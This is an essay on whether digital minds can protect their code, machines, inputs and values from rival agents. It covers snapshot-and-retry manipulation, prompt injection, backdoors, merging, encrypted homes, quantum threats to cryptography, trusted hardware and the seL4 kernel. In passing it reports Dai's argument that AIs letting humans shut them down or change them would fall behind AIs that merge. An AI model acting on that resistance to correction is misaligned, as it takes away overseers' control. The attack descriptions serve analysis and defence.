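# Whether digital minds can secure themselves against hacking and manipulation by rival agents

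## Digital minds, the ways to attack them, and why security bears on merging

A digital mind is an agent whose thinking runs as software. The term covers AI systems and emulated human brains. A brain emulation, which is still hypothetical, would be a program that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. Philosophers dispute whether any present AI system has a mind in the full sense, but the answer makes little difference to its security, because a rival can change a program's goals and take its resources whether or not the program is conscious.

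Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe the minds of biological creatures as a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds, and warn that many moral intuitions assume facts about human nature that need not hold elsewhere in that space. One such fact is that nobody can copy a human mind or change what it wants by editing a file. A digital mind would have to build its own protections against such tampering. If it did so well enough, it could stay independent among its rivals, as a well-defended small country does. Otherwise it might do better to merge with them, which software can do far more literally than countries can.

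Suppose two digital minds, Ash and Birch, share an island. Each owns half of the island's solar panels and runs on its own computers. Ash wants to use spare electricity for mathematics, and Birch wants to use it to desalinate water and restore the wetlands. They trade power when one side's batteries run low, and neither wants to harm the other. But each would get more of what it wants if it controlled all the panels, and each knows the other could reach the same conclusion.

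### What Ash has to protect

Ash's code and memory are files, so a thief who copies them has taken Ash, or at least has another Ash running on the thief's computer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that software piracy among digital minds can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They add that a group of copies may earn its living from know-how contained in its own code, so a single theft could destroy the livelihood of all of them. In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano sketched a defence, an encrypted home where a digital person could live while the computer's owner could neither read nor alter them. His design is a test case for how well cryptography can protect code and memory from theft.

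Ash also depends on its machines. Whoever controls them can pause Ash, deny it computing time or rewrite its memory. An intruder often gains that control through a software flaw, and the most valuable flaws are in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls what every other program can access. seL4, a kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, is a test case for whether a defender can close this route permanently. AI systems that search for software flaws are a test case for whether attackers or defenders gain more when finding flaws takes little effort.

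Even if the files and the machines are safe, Ash still has to take in information such as weather data, readings from its panels and messages from Birch. An adversarial input is one that an attacker chooses to make a system that usually works well behave badly. Superhuman Go programs have lost to weak opponents who found such inputs, so great skill does not guarantee robustness. Prompt injection is a cruder attack on language-model agents, which are programs that use a text-generating AI model to carry out tasks. The attacker hides instructions in a text, and the agent that reads it follows them as if its user had given them.

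A rival can also attack Ash's values. Value corruption is a change in what an agent wants that a rival causes and the agent would have rejected beforehand. An attacker who has broken in could edit the goals directly, but an argument might also work. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, raised this danger in 2018, and experiments on persuasion now test it. Bostrom and Shulman observe that people who unwisely alter their own motives then want to keep the new ones, and the same would hold for motives that a rival instilled. If Birch persuades Ash to care about wetlands above everything else, Ash will not want to change back or feel that it has lost anything.

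Finally, an attacker could reach Ash through the code, data, tools or chips that others supplied to make it, which is called a supply-chain compromise. The worst result would be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Researchers plant backdoors in AI models to test whether the owner of a mind could find one.

### Copying, pausing and rewinding

Ordinary computer security deals with thieves, intruders and malicious inputs, but seldom with an attacker who can practice on the victim. *Secure homes for digital people* describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of a digital person and exposes it to a billion different inputs until one draws the response the attacker wants. Even if the victim is wary in almost every situation, the attacker needs to find only one exception and can build further attacks on it.

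Suppose one cleverly written message in a million would get Ash to give away control of its batteries. If Birch sends messages over the ordinary network, it will almost certainly fail, because Ash stops reading after the first few strange ones. With a stolen snapshot, Birch can start Ash from the same moment, try a message, discard that run and start again. If each message independently works with probability p, at least one of n tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p of one in a million, that is about 63 percent after a million tries and over 99.99 percent after ten million. Ash can't limit the number of tries, as a bank's website does when it locks an account after three wrong passwords, because Birch controls the copy. The real Ash also learns nothing from the failed attempts, because they happen only in copies that Birch discards.

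It is less clear how well the winning message would work on the real Ash, which has had new experiences since the snapshot and may have changed its habits. Bostrom and Shulman expect enough carry-over to worry about. They suggest that an attacker could experiment on exact copies to find psychological weaknesses and refine attacks, then use those attacks on an entire "copy clan", all the minds that share an original. Copying also lowers an attacker's costs. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that because software agents are easy to duplicate, developers can spread the great cost of training one over millions of instances. Attackers can do the same, and the threats the paper lists include swarm attacks and social engineering at scale, which means deceiving great numbers of people or agents into granting access.

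The defender can use these powers too, for example by keeping backups. Bostrom and Shulman propose that earlier saved states of a digital mind could watch the effects of later changes and approve or veto them. A copy of Ash saved last spring, shown the present Ash's sudden enthusiasm for wetlands, would notice that something had gone wrong. This is probably the best defence against value corruption that digital minds have and humans lack, although it fails if Birch has reached the backups first or if the saved Ash falls for the same argument.

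### The balance between attack and defence

The offence–defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. On the island, the natural measure of both is electricity. If Ash can use one day's output a year to shut out any attack Birch has the electricity to try, the balance favours defence. If Birch can break in with ten days' output and Ash would need two hundred to prevent it, the balance favours offence, and even a successful defence leaves Ash little electricity for mathematics.

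The balance between attack and defense can differ from one route to the next, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. Birch needs only enough resources to attack the easiest target among Ash's files, machines, inputs, values and supply chain, while Ash must guard all five. A perfect kernel does little to protect a mind that a well-chosen message can subvert. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by layering their protections, so that an intruder has to get through several. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue for combining restricted permissions, inspection, incentives and monitoring, so that each covers for weaknesses in the others and the whole is much stronger than its breakable parts.

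### Merging

Two or more agents merge when they become, or replace themselves with, one agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. The idea is easiest to state for agents that try to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In the mailing-list message *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) described two AIs creating a third to try to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing over to it all their information and physical assets. If the two AIs are Ash and Birch, and w is the weight on Ash's goals, the new agent maximises w × (Ash's utility) + (1 − w) × (Birch's utility).

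Suppose that the two rate three plans for the island's spare power as follows.

| Plan | Ash's utility | Birch's utility | Merged agent, w = 0.5 | Merged agent, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to mathematics | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All to the wetlands | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A shared schedule | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

With equal weights, the merged agent chooses the shared schedule, which gives each side most of what it wanted. With a weight of 0.9 on Ash, it gives everything to mathematics, and Birch would have done better not to merge. A sensible agent will accept a low weight only if it expects to do even worse without a deal, so Ash has little bargaining power if Birch could easily conquer it.

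Dai expected AIs to merge because merging would let them cooperate more efficiently, rather than because they feared attack. He started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this, but the merged company must permanently pay to make managers and staff serve the owners. Dai argued that two AIs could avoid that permanent expense, because they need to check only once, while building the new agent, that it will pursue the agreed goals. He thought any society of AIs might therefore voluntarily merge into a single agent. Minds that could not merge outright might instead each rewrite their own goals to match the agreed ones, with a trusted third party to verify the change, though he noticed that the process might stall when only two groups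 were left, since there would be no third party.

Eleven years later, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai drew two consequences. The first was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people should care mostly about whether future robots are law-abiding. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected human property, Hanson thought, humans could enjoy a long and prosperous retirement. Dai replied that AIs able to combine their utility functions would have no reason to use law among themselves, so working to preserve human legal institutions for this purpose would probably be futile. The second was that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could apparently not merge with one that does not, and would therefore fall behind if merging is a large advantage.

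Present AI systems have no explicit utility functions that two of them could average. But Dai offered merging only as an example of how AIs might coordinate with little effort, and two agents without explicit utility functions could still negotiate over a successor and build it together. They would find it harder to state what they had agreed to and to check that the successor matched the agreement.

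### Two opposed claims

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that its opening note calls highly speculative, distinguishes a long-run world in which one AI controls everything from one in which several persist in a more or less stable equilibrium. Security affects which of these arrives, an idea that predates the current generation of AI. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) linked the danger of emulated brains to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. They focused on ownership of CPU cycles, the units of work that a processor performs, which serve an emulated person as food, housing and time. If owners can in essence enforce their rights to those cycles, emulation looks comparatively safe, but if thieves can easily take them, its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states.

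Their view of openness depended on the same condition. Publishing the technology would make it safer if operators can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They leaned tentatively towards optimism about security and towards open research. They also thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The security condition is reasonable but covers only computers. Ash could run on a machine that nobody can break into and still lose everything by reading a manipulative message.

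Those who think defence takes few resources conclude that separate agents can coexist. Ash and Birch each devote a little to protection, neither can profit from an attack, and they go on trading electricity. The blog post *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues this from history. If offence had the advantage, countries would attack constantly and keeping an army idle would be wasteful, yet most places have been at peace most of the time. The post predicts that language models and formal verification (machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification) will make hacking prohibitively hard, though still possible. It acknowledges that a single message might subvert a digital mind, and suggests filters and sandboxes (sealed-off environments for handling untrusted material) if such attacks become practical.

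Peterson and colleagues want many advanced AIs to serve many different ends, with none able to dominate, and they consider secure computing a precondition for this. They say most of the techniques have been known since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar software industry is built on foundations that nobody can secure. This obstacle is less discouraging for a digital mind with the means to rebuild its own software from the ground up than it is for human institutions.

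The historical argument seems weaker when applied to digital minds. Conquering a country wrecks much of what the conqueror wanted, but Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds leaves the hardware intact and can put it straight to work. They add that a flaw shared by many targets could expose them all to a single attack, and that peace becomes less stable if victims cannot tell who attacked them.

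If attacking is easy, Ash has reason to fear Birch even when Birch is friendly. Peterson and colleagues describe this problem in discussing defences against advanced nanotechnology weapons. Nobody wants a war, but the fear that someone else will strike first is a reason to strike. They see no simple answer. Merging is one possible way out, because Ash and Birch would no longer be separate agents who could attack each other. This is a benefit beyond avoiding the bargaining costs that Dai had in mind. Its size also depends on whether a defence can be ready before an attack, which is the subject of a formal model of attack, defence and lag between rival AIs.

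But merging also requires some security. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar case, the treaty bot, an AI that two distrustful parties create to enforce an agreement between them. The parties could build it jointly and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one of them cannot detect a hidden flaw or "Trojan horse" that the other slips in. Or the less sophisticated party could build it and the more sophisticated one inspect it, but this fails if the builder is not skilled enough to produce a capable bot. Ash and Birch would face the same difficulty in building the agent that replaces them, with far more at stake. If Birch is so much better at attack that Ash wants to merge, Birch may well be good enough to hide something in it.

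## An encrypted home for a digital person: what cryptography can protect

Cryptography gives a defender a larger advantage than any other branch of security, because a little extra work for the defender multiplies the attacker's work. Suppose Ash encrypts its memory with a 128-bit key, a string of 128 zeros and ones, and Birch steals the encrypted file. There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If Birch's panels supply one megawatt and testing a key uses a trillionth of a joule, which is a generous assumption in Birch's favour, Birch can test 10^18 keys a second. Trying every key would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

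Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys Birch must search but adds almost no work for Ash. AES, the most widely used cipher, comes in 128-bit and 256-bit versions. The longer key takes Ash about 40 percent more work per block of data, because the cipher scrambles each block in 14 rounds instead of 10. It multiplies Birch's work by another 3.4 × 10^38, so a full search would need more energy than the sun will emit in its lifetime.

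### Unproven assumptions and quantum computers

These numbers assume that Birch can find the key only by guessing, which nobody has proved. A general proof that such ciphers have no shortcut would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Cryptographers trust AES because decades of attempts to break it have failed. The lack of proof matters more to a digital mind than to a bank. If Birch keeps the stolen file and somebody finds a shortcut in fifty years, Birch can then run Ash as it was on the day of the theft. Ash cannot protect that copy by changing its own software in the meantime.

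Quantum computers are the best-understood threat of this kind, and they affect two families of cipher differently. In a symmetric cipher such as AES, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Ash would use this kind of cipher for its own memory. In a public-key system, Ash publishes one key and keeps a matching private key secret, so that strangers can send it encrypted messages or check its signature. Ash would need this to sign contracts with Birch. The public-key systems in common use, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are secure only if it is hard to factor large numbers or to solve a related problem called the discrete logarithm. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems quickly.

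No existing quantum computer is big enough to run Shor's algorithm on keys of the usual size, but estimates of the size needed have fallen fast. An earlier design for breaking RSA with 2,048-bit keys needed 20 million physical qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer. Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) to under 100,000, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) to about 23,000.

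| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* | under 1 million | under a week | flat grid, each qubit linked to its neighbours |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | under 100,000 | about a month | each qubit linked to ten others, not all in one plane |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "cat qubits" that almost never suffer one of the two main kinds of error |

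Much of the fall comes from bolder assumptions about hardware that nobody has built. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops cat qubits, assume that the rarer kind of error strikes a qubit about once in 100 years, a far lower rate than any laboratory has measured. If it strikes about once an hour, they estimate that the machine needs some 45,000 qubits. They also estimate that breaking the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses would take at most 30,000 cat qubits and about an hour. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that the same curve would take half a million ordinary superconducting qubits, and describes that route as better understood and probably more feasible.

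Algorithms have improved as well as assumptions. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for better circuits. They cut the number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive steps, by up to 78.6 percent compared with Gidney's design. Their circuit needs more error-corrected qubits than Gidney's smallest ones, so part of the gain comes from using more qubits to save time. Still, an attacker can now automate some of the work of reducing the resources an attack needs.

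Defenders are moving to public-key systems based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm for these problems. Ash could start with these systems, but researchers have scrutinized them less than AES. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that designers choose larger lattice keys partly in case attacks improve.

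Symmetric ciphers are in much less danger from quantum computers, as Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, a blog post of April 2026. The relevant quantum method, Grover's algorithm, finds one right answer among N possibilities in about 0.8 × √N steps, which for a 128-bit key is a little under 2^64. The steps must run one after another, and at a microsecond each they would take hundreds of thousands of years. Four machines searching a quarter of the keys each would finish only twice as fast as one, because the number of steps falls with the square root of the number of keys. To finish within ten years, an attacker would need about 140 trillion machines with 724 error-corrected qubits each. Valsorda estimates that this would take about 4 × 10^23 times the computing resources needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve.

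The American standards agency NIST reached a similar conclusion by counting elementary operations. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) reports NIST's estimate that a quantum search for an AES-128 key takes 2^170 operations divided by the number that one machine can perform in a row. NIST allows 2^64 operations in a row for a machine that runs for a decade, so the search would take 2^106 operations in total, against 2^143 for an ordinary computer. Later work lowered the 2^170 figure to about 2^157. For a machine that runs for a thousand years, NIST allows 2^96 operations in a row, enough for a single quantum computer to complete the search without splitting it. Human institutions can reasonably ignore a thousand-year attack, but Ash may not want to, and a 256-bit key would multiply the work of even Grover's search by 2^64.

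### The home and the locked program

Encryption works well for a file that nobody is using, but Ash must decrypt its memory to think, and the owner of the computer can then read it. *Secure homes for digital people* is Christiano's attempt to solve this problem for a digital person who runs on an adversary's hardware.

He starts by writing the home, an ordinary program that surrounds the digital person and controls everything that reaches them. The occupant decides whether and how to hear each message, and can visit a virtual world that someone else runs and leave it at once. They have private storage and can pause for as long as they like. Nobody else can edit their mental state directly. The home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of operations a second without adding much to the cost of running a human-like mind, so the occupant could live well.

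Then he scrambles the person and the home together, using indistinguishability obfuscation. The result still runs, and the scrambling gives a limited guarantee that its inner workings stay hidden. Take two programs of equal size that always give the same outputs, for example one that computes (x + 1)² and another that computes x² + 2x + 1. Someone who holds a scrambled version of one can't feasibly tell which program it came from. Cryptographers would have preferred a scrambled program that reveals nothing except its inputs and outputs, but early research proved that this is impossible for programs in general, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The weaker guarantee is still strong enough to hide a secret key in carefully designed programs.

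Christiano's design needs such a key because obfuscation applies to a single fixed calculation, while a person is a process that runs for years. He therefore obfuscates a controller that advances the person by one step and contains a key that nobody outside it knows. Each step of Ash's life would go as follows.

1. Birch, who operates the computer, gives the controller Ash's encrypted memory and a new input.
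2. The controller checks that the memory carries its own signature, and stops if it does not.
3. It decrypts the memory and runs Ash for one step.
4. It encrypts and signs the new memory, and returns it to Birch together with anything that Ash wants to say.

Ash's memory is readable only inside the scrambled program. If Birch changes one digit of the encrypted file, the signature check fails. According to Christiano, a hostile operator can only run several copies of the person, restore an old snapshot, or stop the person early. The design assumes that Ash has destroyed every unprotected copy of itself, since one forgotten backup would defeat the protection.

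### What the protection costs

Christiano estimated that obfuscation slows a computation by a factor closer to 10^10 than to 10. He did not expect research to make obfuscation fast enough to use on a whole digital person, so he looked for ways to obfuscate as little as possible.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without being able to read it. For example, Ash can have Birch's computer add 7 and 5 without revealing either number. Ash adds a secret 40 to the 7 and a secret 20 to the 5, and sends Birch 47 and 25. Birch's computer adds them and returns 72. Ash subtracts the two secrets, 60 in total, and gets 12. Real schemes also allow multiplication, which together with addition is enough to run any program.

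Homomorphic encryption isn't enough by itself, because Ash's replies to Birch would be encrypted too. Something must decrypt them, and if Birch had the key, it could also decrypt Ash's memory. So a small obfuscated controller keeps the key and decrypts only the replies. It also checks that the outside computer did the calculation correctly. Without that check, Birch could get the controller to decrypt a piece of Ash's memory by labelling it as a reply.

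Christiano guessed that homomorphic encryption would eventually slow computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He thought that checking an outside computer's work might slow it by a factor closer to 2 than to 100, provided the proofs still hold against an attacker who can rewind the machine that makes them. Checking doesn't hide the data, but he hoped that the regular structure of a brain simulation would make hiding it much easier than in the general case. It does not matter if an observer learns that the computer is simulating a brain, as long as the brain's state stays secret. He would not have been surprised by a total slowdown of 2, and he also thought 10 or 10,000 quite plausible.

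The range is wide enough to decide whether the home is of any use.

| Slowdown | Time for one second of Ash's thought |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 seconds |
| 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 10,000 | about 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 10^10 | about 317 years |

At a slowdown of 2, Ash gives up half its thinking speed for near-complete privacy, and many minds would accept that. At a slowdown of 10,000, a sentence that would otherwise take Ash five seconds takes nearly 14 hours, and Birch can think for all of that time. The encryption still works, but Ash can no longer compete with Birch at anything else.

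Obfuscation today is far from the useful end of that table. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) welcomed the theory but warned that simple calculations took several days. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replaced one bottleneck of earlier schemes with simple matrix products, and estimate that this step became at least 2^118 times faster. But they also say in the abstract, revised in June 2026, that obfuscation "remains far from practical".

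The paper's improved step takes less than 10^−31 percent of the estimated time for a complete evaluation. If the step lasts even a billionth of a second, the evaluation lasts more than 10^24 seconds, or over 10^16 years. The obfuscated function is a pseudorandom function, which turns an input into random-looking output, and an ordinary computer can evaluate one in under a microsecond. The implied slowdown is therefore more than a factor of 10^30. This is a rough inference from a single ratio, and another breakthrough like the one in the paper could remove most of the slowdown. But Christiano's 10^10 looks optimistic for general-purpose obfuscation.

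Working code lags behind the estimates. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025), Suegami said the implementation hid a single key rather than a whole program, supported only linear operations, and used parameters that might be too optimistic about security. His team's plan for 2026, PSE's *Machina iO*, listed the work as 10 percent complete and aimed to obfuscate programs with inputs of at least 64 bits, the equivalent of eight letters of text.

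The security of these schemes is also less settled than that of AES. The best-founded obfuscation schemes use a kind of elliptic-curve mathematics that a large quantum computer would break. The lattice versions are meant to survive one, but they need newer assumptions. Researchers had already found attacks on one family of them, and Suegami discussed those attacks and the changes that would avoid them. Diamond iO adds a new assumption of its own. So a home Ash built from today's designs would be unusably slow and less certain to stay secure than an encrypted file.

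Homomorphic encryption is much further along than obfuscation, and companies already use it for small, specialised tasks. On ordinary processors it typically makes programs thousands to millions of times slower, depending on the program, but engineers are building special chips to reduce this. Christiano's figure of a 100- to 1,000-fold slowdown is a reasonable hope for the homomorphic encryption part of the design. The main obstacle now is the need for an obfuscated controller.

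### Rewinding

Even if all of this worked and added little overhead, Birch could still use the snapshot attack, trying messages on copies of Ash until one works. No program on an ordinary computer can prevent this, because a rerun from a saved file looks exactly like the original run from the inside. Ash would also not remember secrets it had let slip before a reset. Christiano concluded that a person with only the encrypted home would escape the worst abuses but could not trust the basic nature of their reality.

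His simplest remedy is trusted hardware, a small tamper-resistant chip that follows fixed rules even when an adversary owns the machine. The chip holds a secret signing key and a counter. It signs each input together with the counter's current value, then increases the counter by one. The home accepts an input only if it has the chip's signature and the number the home expects next.

Suppose the counter stands at 42 when Birch sends a message. The chip signs the message as number 42 and moves to 43. Ash refuses the request, so Birch restores the earlier snapshot, whose next input must be number 42, and tries a better message. But the chip will sign the new message only as number 43, so the home rejects it. Birch can replay the original message with its old signature, but will get the same refusal. To make a legitimate copy, Ash names a second chip to keep the copy's count. A trusted third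 party could do the chip's work instead, but Ash would have to wait for a round trip to them at every new input.

This lock interferes with Ash's best defence against value corruption, which is to let earlier saved copies of itself judge its later changes. A copy from last spring could not take in new information, because its counter would be months behind. Ash would instead have to set aside a separate copy in advance, with its own chip, and keep it away from whatever persuaded the original.

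Christiano also described a version with simpler devices. Each one holds two secrets and will reveal either of them, but never both. The secrets are a trusted manufacturer's signatures on the device's serial number followed by a 0 or a 1. Before each step, the home has a list of 100 devices. Birch provides the next input and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the step after. The home runs these through a hash function, which condenses them into a fingerprint of 100 zeros and ones. Each digit determines which secret Birch must get from the corresponding device, so if the seventh digit is 1, Birch needs the seventh device's "1" secret. If Birch goes back and tries a different input, at least one digit of the fingerprint changes, and Birch needs a secret that the device will no longer reveal.

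One hundred devices are probably too few. Birch can write many harmless variants of two messages and look for any pair, one from each set, that shares a fingerprint. For a 100-bit fingerprint this takes about 2^50 attempts, which Birch's megawatt could do in about a thousandth of a second. Valsorda notes that such attacks generally halve a hash's security in bits, so designers use 256-bit fingerprints to get 128 bits of protection. With 256 devices a step and one input a second, Ash would use up about 22 million devices a day. It would have to process its inputs in large, infrequent batches, which would slow conversation.

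Christiano's last remedy replaces the trusted chip with a small quantum computer. He gave it at least 85 percent odds of working but called it sketchier than the rest. It relies on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The quantum computer holds a secret in a superposition, a combination of two values, and can read out either value but not both. Before each step, the home requires the quantum computer to transform the secret irreversibly and prove that it has done so. Birch can't go back to an earlier step, because the earlier secret no longer exists. The scheme protects the occupant only after they have set up the secret, so an older copy remains exposed. It also fails against an attacker whose quantum computer is big enough to run the whole home in superposition.

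Cryptographers have since developed a closely related idea, the one-shot signature. According to Muraleedharan and colleagues, a group proposed it in 2020 with a flaw in the security proof and without a full construction, and others repaired the proof and built the first concrete scheme in 2025. The signing key is a quantum state. Signing a message measures and destroys that state, so each key can sign only once. A home could require every input to carry a signature from the current key and to name the next one. If someone then rewound Ash to an earlier point, the home would require a signature from a key that had already been used, and nobody could make a new one.

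Muraleedharan and colleagues designed circuits for creating keys and signing but left out the obfuscation that the scheme needs to be secure, because even the best current methods required too many computing resources. They also found that their simplified design lets an attacker clone a key unless the obfuscation covers more of the circuit. Someone trustworthy must also generate the scheme's public parameters at the start. The quantum remedy therefore reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it, and like the encrypted home, it depends on practical obfuscation, which isn't yet available.

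### How well trusted hardware keeps its secrets

The tamper-resistant chip is therefore the only remedy that anyone could build soon, and recent experience with such chips is discouraging. The closest technology in wide use is the trusted execution environment, an isolated area inside an ordinary processor that encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operating system can't read it. Cloud companies use it so that customers don't have to trust the cloud's own software.

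In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks on it, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both place a small device called an interposer between the memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces them to a shared weakness. Current processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text, as long as the key doesn't change. TEE.fail works out secrets from these repetitions. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same physical location and accesses protected data through the second address. Fixing the weakness requires new hardware. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption at every write.

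An attacker may not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The processor uses this secret to derive the keys that sign reports of its own state, so an attacker who has it can forge proof that a compromised machine is sound and up to date. If a similar attack exposed the signing key in Ash's chip, Birch could imitate the counter in software, restart it at any number and rewind Ash as often as it liked.

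Manufacturers never promised protection from everyone. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, the design assumes that whoever houses the machine won't attack it physically, and attacks such as TEE.fail confirm that this was the right limit to set. Machines in a guarded data centre are safer because they are harder to attack physically. That is good enough for a company renting servers from a firm with a reputation to protect, but Ash, in Birch's hands, needs protection from the physical attacks that the guarantee excludes.

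Christiano's chip may still be possible despite these failures. The attacked processors protect billions of bytes of memory outside the chip, and an interposer exploits that arrangement. A counter and one signing key would fit inside a single small chip with no external memory, which gives an attacker far less to work on. But Birch could have the chip for decades and practise on others of the same model. Physical attacks on AMD's processors have also targeted the small internal unit that guards their root secret. It seems safer to assume that tamper-resistant hardware makes rewinding difficult, not impossible. Ash could also use chips from several manufacturers and require all of them to sign each input.

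### Where the home fails

Christiano conceded several weaknesses that no chip would fix. Someone might break the cryptography by exploiting a mistaken assumption or a careless implementation, or by using the giant computers of the far future. The home's software might also contain a flaw, and an attacker could send it trillions of malicious inputs to find one that makes it leak the occupant's code. He thought this would be fatal under ordinary programming practice unless the home were extremely simple. In the long run, he expected writing a secure home to be easier than making the cryptography fast enough. That expectation depends largely on machine-checked proofs about software.

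The occupant is another weakness, because Birch might persuade Ash to hand over its own source code, and the home would transmit it like any other message. Christiano suggested that he might deny himself the ability to inspect his own code, but thought that enough persuasion could probably still get him into trouble, especially if the attacker could rewind him. Keeping Ash to a single timeline would help a good deal, since Birch would get one attempt at each argument rather than a billion.

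Encryption also doesn't protect what Ash reveals in conversation. If Birch records years of Ash's conversations, it could train a model to imitate Ash and practise its arguments on the imitation, without decrypting the home. How well this would work depends on how faithful the imitation is, but each conversation would improve it. An operator can also always stop the computer, so if Birch holds the only copy of Ash, the home prevents Birch from misusing Ash but not from deleting it. Because Ash can pause inside the home, Birch would gain little from kidnapping it, but Birch could still seize the solar panels and computers for its own use.

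For these reasons Christiano expected cryptography to play a minor part. He thought it would probably stay too expensive for most digital people, and that trust and physical control were very likely to solve the problem instead. On this view, Ash's best protection is to own its computers and keep Birch away from them. Christiano also guessed that many digital people would crowd into shared computing centres, because distance would slow their conversations, and would depend on whoever ran the centre much as people in cities depend on their water supply.

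Ash can combine the two approaches by running unencrypted on machines it guards and keeping encrypted backups elsewhere. It can split the keys among several places so that no single theft yields both a backup and its keys. Symmetric encryption takes little computation and makes a stolen backup useless to Birch without the keys. The running copy is then exposed mainly through the software on Ash's own machines, since the locked door that keeps out an interposer doesn't stop an intruder on the network.

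## The seL4 kernel and the DARPA helicopter: what proofs about software can protect

Intruders on a network mostly get in through mistakes in software. Testing can find mistakes but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can rule them out, within limits. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do, and then constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof.

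Suppose one of Ash's programs has to find the number halfway between two others, a and b, where a is the smaller. Its machine stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. The obvious method is to add the two and halve the result. This works for 10 and 20 but fails for 100 and 200, because the machine can't store 300. The sum wraps around to 44, and the program answers 22. A mistake of this kind remained in Java's standard library for about nine years, because it shows up only with very large numbers.

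Suppose the specification requires the answer to lie between a and b. Nobody can prove that the first method meets this requirement, but the program could compute a + (b − a)/2 instead. Since b − a is never negative, the answer is at least a. Since half of b − a is no more than b − a, the answer is at most b, and no step produces a number too large to store. This argument covers every possible pair. On an ordinary 64-bit machine there are 2^128 pairs, the same as the number of keys in the search that would take Birch ten trillion years.

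The example also shows how a valid proof can mislead. A program that always returns *a* meets the same specification but is useless, and the mistake would be in the specification.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

One mistake in the kernel can undo every other protection on the machine. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and that programmers typically leave one to three bugs in every thousand lines. seL4, which Heiser helped to develop, has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines, but at that rate it would still contain 10 to 36 bugs. It is small because it only keeps programs apart and lets them communicate, leaving file storage, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs.

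Programs on seL4 get all their authority from capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder certain rights over one thing, such as a block of memory or a message channel. Suppose Ash's machine runs Ash and a separate program that receives messages from Birch. The message program holds a capability to put messages into Ash's mailbox, and no other capability to anything outside its own memory.

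*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by the kernel's developers, describes three theorems that apply to such an arrangement. Authority confinement means the message program can't gain more authority than the arrangement allows. Integrity means it can't alter Ash's memory outside the mailbox, and confidentiality means it can't read what Ash hasn't shared. Heiser adds a proof of availability, which means the message program can't use up Ash's share of memory. All of this holds even if Birch takes over the message program completely.

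These theorems are about the abstract specification, a description in logic of how the kernel responds to each request. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how the team connected it to the code. They wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and translated it automatically into a more detailed specification. They wrote the real kernel by hand in C, for speed. Then they proved that the detailed specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the detailed one does. So if the abstract specification never lets the message program write to Ash's memory, the C code never does either.

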